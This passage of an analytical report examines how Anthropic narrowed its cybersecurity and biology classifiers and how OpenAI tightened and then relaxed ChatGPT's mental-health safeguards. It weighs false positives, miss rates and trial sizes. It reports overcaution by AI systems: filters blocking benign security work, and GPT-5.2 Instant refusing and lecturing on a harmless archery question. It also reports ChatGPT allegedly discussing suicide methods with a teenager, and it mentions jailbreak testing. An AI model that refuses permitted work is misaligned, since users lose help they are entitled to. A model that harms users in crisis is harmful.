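| Prohibited | Ransomware, exfiltrating stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
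| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, incident response | Allow, so any block is a mistake |

These categories help explain why outside tests got such different results. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its cybersecurity questions, while Endor Labs, a software security company, saw none when it asked Fable 5 to fix 200 vulnerabilities.

Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. It therefore accepts some requests that the earlier rules blocked on purpose, which would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate. Anthropic also reports making the classifier more precise, but doesn't say how much of the 60% reduction came from each change.

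Suppose the old filter intervened 50 times on harmless coding, 35 times on searches for vulnerabilities, and 15 times on penetration tests and exploits. The new filter intervenes 25 times on harmless coding, never on searches for vulnerabilities, which the old policy forbade, and 15 times on penetration tests and exploits. Interventions fall from 100 to 40, or by 60%. Better accuracy accounts for 25 points of that drop and the new policy for 35. Under the old rules, false positives fall by only half. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the September change as 60% fewer false positives.

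A developer that makes a filter more accurate must show that it doesn't miss more attacks than before, while one that adopts a more permissive policy must show that the newly allowed answers do little harm, perhaps because other models already give them. In September, Anthropic described finding vulnerabilities as defensive work, but offered no evidence in its announcement that rival models could now find the ones it had previously reserved.

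A developer can tell whether a narrower filter's gains come from better accuracy or a change in policy by running the old and new filters on the same requests and having reviewers label each request under both sets of rules. When only the new filter lets a request through, the gain comes from accuracy if the old rules already allowed the request, and from policy if they forbade it.

The biology revision also mixed the two. Anthropic credits a classifier that better detects "subtle differences" between harmless and dual-use questions. But the company had deliberately blocked many questions it considered almost certainly harmless, so part of the 85% came from its decision to stop blocking them.

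### How many attacks the new filters miss

Neither the August nor the September announcement gives the share of dangerous requests that the new filters miss. For biology, Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier still generally triggers. For cybersecurity, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest of five levels on the scale Anthropic proposed in July, so this result doesn't rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity.

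Whether narrowing was right could depend on the missing figure. In a million requests, the example filter from earlier sections wrongly blocks 9,999 and catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. The table shows what happens if the developer cuts those false positives by 85%. Narrowing does net harm if the catches it gives up were worth more, on average, than the amount shown.

| Dangerous requests the narrower filter catches | At $2 per false positive | At $52 per false positive |
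|---|---|---|
| 94 (one fewer) | $17,000 | $442,000 |
| 85 (ten fewer) | $1,700 | $44,200 |

Anthropic could produce such a figure, since it published one for its 2025 classifiers, based on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. It would need a test of similar size. By the formula used earlier for user trials, reliably distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 6% one takes about 8,100 attacks per filter, or fewer if both filters are tested on the same attacks. Attackers might use a breakdown by topic to decide where to try, but a single overall percentage would help them very little.

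### Verified access

Narrowing doesn't help people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Anthropic has a cybersecurity programme and a life sciences programme for them. Approved users can get Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable but has more permissive safeguards for their field.

Biologists waited months for their own access programme. At launch, Anthropic said that some researchers could join a biology programme in the coming weeks. In August, *Claude accelerates protein design* still described such a programme as a priority, and life science research remained off limits in Anthropic's most capable model. By September 1 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, but only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply.

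The cybersecurity programme began in April with one level of access. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers and the addition of Mythos 5.1. The table lists the main terms of Anthropic's current rules.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids or payment networks |
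| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Extra demands | Identity check, secure logins | Background checks, company-controlled devices, proof of expertise | Managed devices, review with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. From December 15, Defense members must also use logins that resist phishing and give up API keys, the passwords that let software connect to the model. These requirements are meant to stop a thief from taking over an approved account and getting past the filters, but they are hardest for small teams to meet. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for a year, employ two certified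 testers and show evidence of recent work.

The programme excludes some honest users. People on Claude's free plan can't join, which probably rules out many students. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access, so a capable defender may not qualify because of where it operates. The company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

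Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked one spring morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this was only one person, under the earlier, simpler programme.

More basically, the programme partly makes users prove who they are to escape the filter's mistakes. Anthropic's July rules classify as benign both incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face's team was doing that month. In October, Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and told affected professionals to apply. If the filter applied the July rules correctly, these people wouldn't need an exemption for that work.

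### What changed with Fable 5.2

Anthropic reduced the blocking again with Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests in three products showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). In that case, the filters blocked programmers and security workers far more often than people asking about biology after the August revision.

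The filters still cover penetration testing, writing exploits and most biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same fallback models as before, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable has improved twice since June while the cybersecurity fallback has stayed the same, so security workers now lose more capability when a request is blocked than they did at launch.

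Some of the fall may have come from security professionals who got access to Mythos in October and so no longer trigger Fable's filters. Running both versions on the same requests would avoid this problem.

According to Pogorelec, Anthropic considers the new safeguards to be as robust as Fable 5.1's. To check that, outsiders would need both versions' miss rates on the same set of attacks.

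## Loosening a safeguard, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more careful in conversations about mental health and emotional attachment. Users later complained that its most-used model refused harmless questions and preached, and in March 2026 OpenAI released a more relaxed one. OpenAI changed how its model behaved, whereas Anthropic had narrowed filters that sit outside its model. OpenAI reported how often the looser model broke its safety policies but not how many needless refusals it avoided, which is the opposite of the gap in Anthropic's evidence.

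### Why OpenAI tightened ChatGPT

Reports of users in crisis continued after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide that month, and his family alleges that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him more than 200 times. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

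OpenAI first announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would pass conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It also updated the default model on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. OpenAI trained the model to notice distress, avoid affirming delusions, encourage contact with other people and direct users to crisis helplines.

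OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of a crisis. The last column applies those rates to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Users, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
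| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Small detection errors can badly distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, three times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection produces some false positives and that the estimates may change significantly.

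At most 0.37% of users showed any of these signs, so making the model more cautious with everyone mostly affects people who show no sign of crisis. On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

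Users campaigning to keep GPT-4o also objected to the rerouting, complaining that OpenAI was sending them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Critics later objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard for the same reason.

Altman also promised erotica for verified adults by December. OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system was wrong about 10% of the time. If a tenth of users were teenagers and the system erred equally often in both directions, then out of every 100 users, it would wrongly give one teenager access and deny access to nine adults.

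### What the GPT-5.1 scores measure

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a month after tightening the default model's safeguards. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares five models, which makes the scores easy to misread. "Instant" models answer most everyday chats, and "Thinking" models reason longer before answering.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
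|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

Each score is the share of test conversations in which the model's reply did not break OpenAI's policies. The mental-health test covers users who may have delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional-reliance test covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Instant scored much higher than the August model on both tests but slightly lower than the October one. On the mental-health test, it failed in 11.7% of conversations, about twice the October model's 5.6%.

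Those failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. The conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI includes bad replies from older models in them, so the new model has to recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong.

The scores also leave out much of what a distressed person needs, because they record only whether a reply was unsafe. An unhelpful reply can pass if it breaks no policy. If a grieving user asks how to tell a child about a death and the model offers only a helpline number, the score may not register any harm.

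OpenAI also compared the models on live traffic, and the results sometimes differed from the tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test, but it gave real users fewer undesirable replies, a result OpenAI reports with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant may have got worse on emotional reliance both in the test and on live traffic, though the live evidence was weak.

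The scores also show why a developer should keep checking its fallback model. In September, GPT-5 Thinking was the safer model for someone with delusions, because the Instant model of the time scored only 25.1% on the delusions test. After the October update, the Instant model scored twice as high as GPT-5 Thinking on that test. GPT-5 Thinking still did better on self-harm, so which model was safer depended on the kind of crisis.

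### Why OpenAI relaxed GPT-5.2 Instant

GPT-5.2 followed in December. OpenAI said it gave fewer undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance than earlier models, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. But users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded preachy, especially on sensitive topics. OpenAI acknowledged both problems when it announced the model's successor on March 3 in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and admitted that the older model could also make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings.

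One example concerns a user who asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant begins by refusing to help anyone hit a real target at long range, because this could make a weapon more effective. It then offers safer alternatives, such as fictional numbers or a simulator for a game, and gives the textbook formula for how far a projectile travels:

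range = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

Here *v* is the arrow's speed, *θ* is the launch angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. GPT-5.3 Instant's reply has the same formula but starts on the task immediately. It includes questions about the bow, the distance and the wind, and a calculation that an arrow launched at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance. It gives the usual range of real arrows as 200 to 350 metres.

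The caution of the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, prevented almost nothing here, because anyone could put a real arrow's speed into the formula it had just supplied. The user lost a minute or two reading about what the model wouldn't do, which counts as a nuisance on the severity scale used earlier for refusals. A test that counted only outright refusals would not have recorded this delay, because the model did eventually help.

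In another example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opens by telling them they are "not broken". This sounds like a reply to someone in distress, so training for crises may have affected the model's replies in ordinary conversations, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the cause.

OpenAI picked these examples to illustrate the improvement, so they can't show how common the problem was. The announcement says that GPT-5.3 Instant "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" but gives no rate for either model. It does give figures for factual errors, including a 26.8% reduction on difficult medical, legal and financial questions when the model can search the web.

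### Which safety scores fell

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how safety changed between two models. In May, the company's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported new tests of the same two models. The table shows the share of replies that were within policy in each set of results.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.3, March | GPT-5.2, May | GPT-5.3, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
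| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% | 94.0% | 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% | 93.6% | 88.4% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.5% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 86.7% |

In March, GPT-5.3 appeared to have become less safe on sexual content and self-harm but safer on nonviolent illicit behaviour, such as fraud. OpenAI said safety also fell on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour, but with low statistical significance. It gave no confidence intervals or numbers of prompts for any of the changes. By the formula used earlier for user trials, reliably detecting a fall the size of the one on self-harm would take about 1,650 prompts per model, or fewer if both models answered the same prompts.

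The May results support only some of these findings. Performance on nonviolent illicit behaviour declined slightly instead of improving, and performance on graphic violence improved instead of declining. The declines on sexual content and self-harm were larger than before. Performance on violent illicit behaviour declined again, so that decline may have been real despite OpenAI's initial caution. The second test is not fully independent, because OpenAI may have reused many of the prompts and may have updated the models or the grading between the tests.

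As before, OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so a fall from 92.3% to 89.5% doesn't mean ChatGPT mishandled one in ten real conversations about self-harm. For sexual content, OpenAI also had safeguards outside the model to stop explicit replies from reaching users. The fall still counts as a failure rather than a planned relaxation, because the test measures breaches of the policy OpenAI had chosen to keep.

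In emergency triage, GPT-5.3 also got worse at knowing when to ask for more details before referring someone to care. Its score fell by 10.1 percentage points on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The published figure doesn't show whether the model more often asked needless questions, which could delay an ambulance for someone with chest pain, or more often asked too little, which could send someone with a bruise to hospital. GPT-5.3 got better at asking for missing information in other situations.

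None of this shows that relaxing refusals caused the declines, because the release also changed the model's tone, its use of web results and its factual accuracy.

A rough calculation shows why the small falls could matter. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. If the failure rate on those messages rose by 2.8 percentage points, as in the March test, the model would give 14 more bad replies per million messages. The true increase is probably much smaller because the test uses difficult cases. Suppose the looser model also avoided 10,000 needless refusals or lectures.

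If one in 1,000 of the extra bad replies led to a death, and a life is valued at $8.75 million as before, each avoided lecture would have to be worth about $12 to offset the deaths. If one in 100,000 did, 12 cents would be enough. Nobody knows which death rate is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from policy scores whether the looser model did more harm than good.

### Whether users in crisis were better off

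A policy score is a surrogate for what happens to the person, and the model with the better score can have the worse outcomes. In an invented comparison, two models are each used by 1,000 people in crisis. The stricter model gives 950 of them a helpline number, and 10% of those people (95) call. The looser one gives the number to only 900, but it talks with them for longer first, and 15% (135) call.

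| | Stricter model | Looser model |
|---|---|---|
| Given a helpline number | 950 | 900 |
| Called the helpline | 95 | 135 |

The stricter model scores higher on giving a helpline number, but fewer of its users speak to anyone. A warm, open-ended conversation might instead persuade people that they don't need a helpline, and then counting satisfied users would make the looser model look better than it was.

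Clinicians' ratings are a better check than an automatic score, but they still measure the quality of replies instead of outcomes. For the October update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a three-point fall in a policy score may partly reflect how OpenAI defined a good reply.

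Tests can also be unlike real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that most safety evaluations of AI for mental health use small sets of simulated cases, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble real users' language. They repeated four published tests, including one on assessing suicide risk, and also used 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI, which develops AI for mental health, so others should repeat the comparison on general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

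OpenAI looked at real use before launching GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. But it did not report the size of the trial, and how reassuring the result is depends on that. Suppose a million users tried each model for a week. About 1,500 in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the old model gave 2% of them a bad reply, that would be 30 people. If the new model raised the number to 40, OpenAI could easily have dismissed the increase, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a quarter of the time.

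Even a large trial of this kind would measure only replies. To find out whether people were better off, OpenAI would have to assign users to the two models at random and follow everyone who showed signs of crisis, including those who closed the app after reading a helpline number. It would need to track whether they reached a person who could help, whether their suicidal thoughts eased, and whether they harmed themselves.

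Suppose 1% of these people attempt suicide within a month, and researchers want to detect a rise to 1.2%. They would need about 43,000 people in crisis in each group, by the same formula. ChatGPT has enough such users, but OpenAI usually can't see what happens after a chat ends. Researchers would need people's consent to contact them later or check their medical records. They would also have to allow for missing replies, since someone in hospital is less likely to answer a survey.

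Such a trial would be ethical only if clinicians honestly disagreed about which model was better, and it would need a monitoring board with the power to stop it early.

Counting referrals would not be enough. In response to a wrongful death lawsuit over a US teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Such encouragement may be worth giving even if the person doesn't act on it, but researchers can't then count it as a rescue. They should also track people whom the model wrongly treats as suicidal. A novelist who keeps receiving helpline numbers may just be annoyed, but someone who wanted to discuss a past crisis may stop talking about it.

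### What later models changed

OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT more cautious with particular people instead of with everyone. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify if the user might need support. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. If someone says on Monday that they want to die and on Tuesday asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines, ChatGPT can take Monday's conversation into account.

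OpenAI reports that safe replies about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in long test conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. It gives no starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This comparison is a good test of whether most people lose anything, but it can miss harm to the few people the system misjudges. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken one could make ChatGPT respond overly cautiously to someone for no reason visible in the current conversation.

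GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, had significantly lower safety scores than GPT-5.3 Instant for sexual content and graphic violence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, shows that updates in May and June largely fixed this. The next table gives the card's results for simulated conversations about self-harm.

| Model | Replies within policy |
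|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at release | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

The final fall was statistically significant. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, having seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in live trials. It had made the same observation in March and May, and each time it promised to investigate why its tests and live trials gave different results. Either the tests exaggerate problems that real users seldom meet, or the trials are too small to detect them. Publishing the size of the trials and the margins of error would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

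Comparing scores from different system cards would make matters worse. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated self-harm conversations in March, 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August. OpenAI warns that its tests and grading change over time. Comparing the March score for GPT-5.3 with the August score for GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest a slight decline, although the August card shows an 8.5-point improvement.

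The main gap in OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.3 was whether reducing needless caution had weakened protection. OpenAI addressed this in September with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra did better than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on both, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. It also improved on conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm. If these results hold in everyday use, OpenAI reduced needless caution without giving up protection.

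OpenAI published less complete evidence for the version of GPT-6.2 it put into ordinary chats in November. The release notes copied in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026) report that its replies met safety policies 91% to 94% of the time in challenging conversations, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-6. They don't include how often either model refused harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement rather than greater caution.
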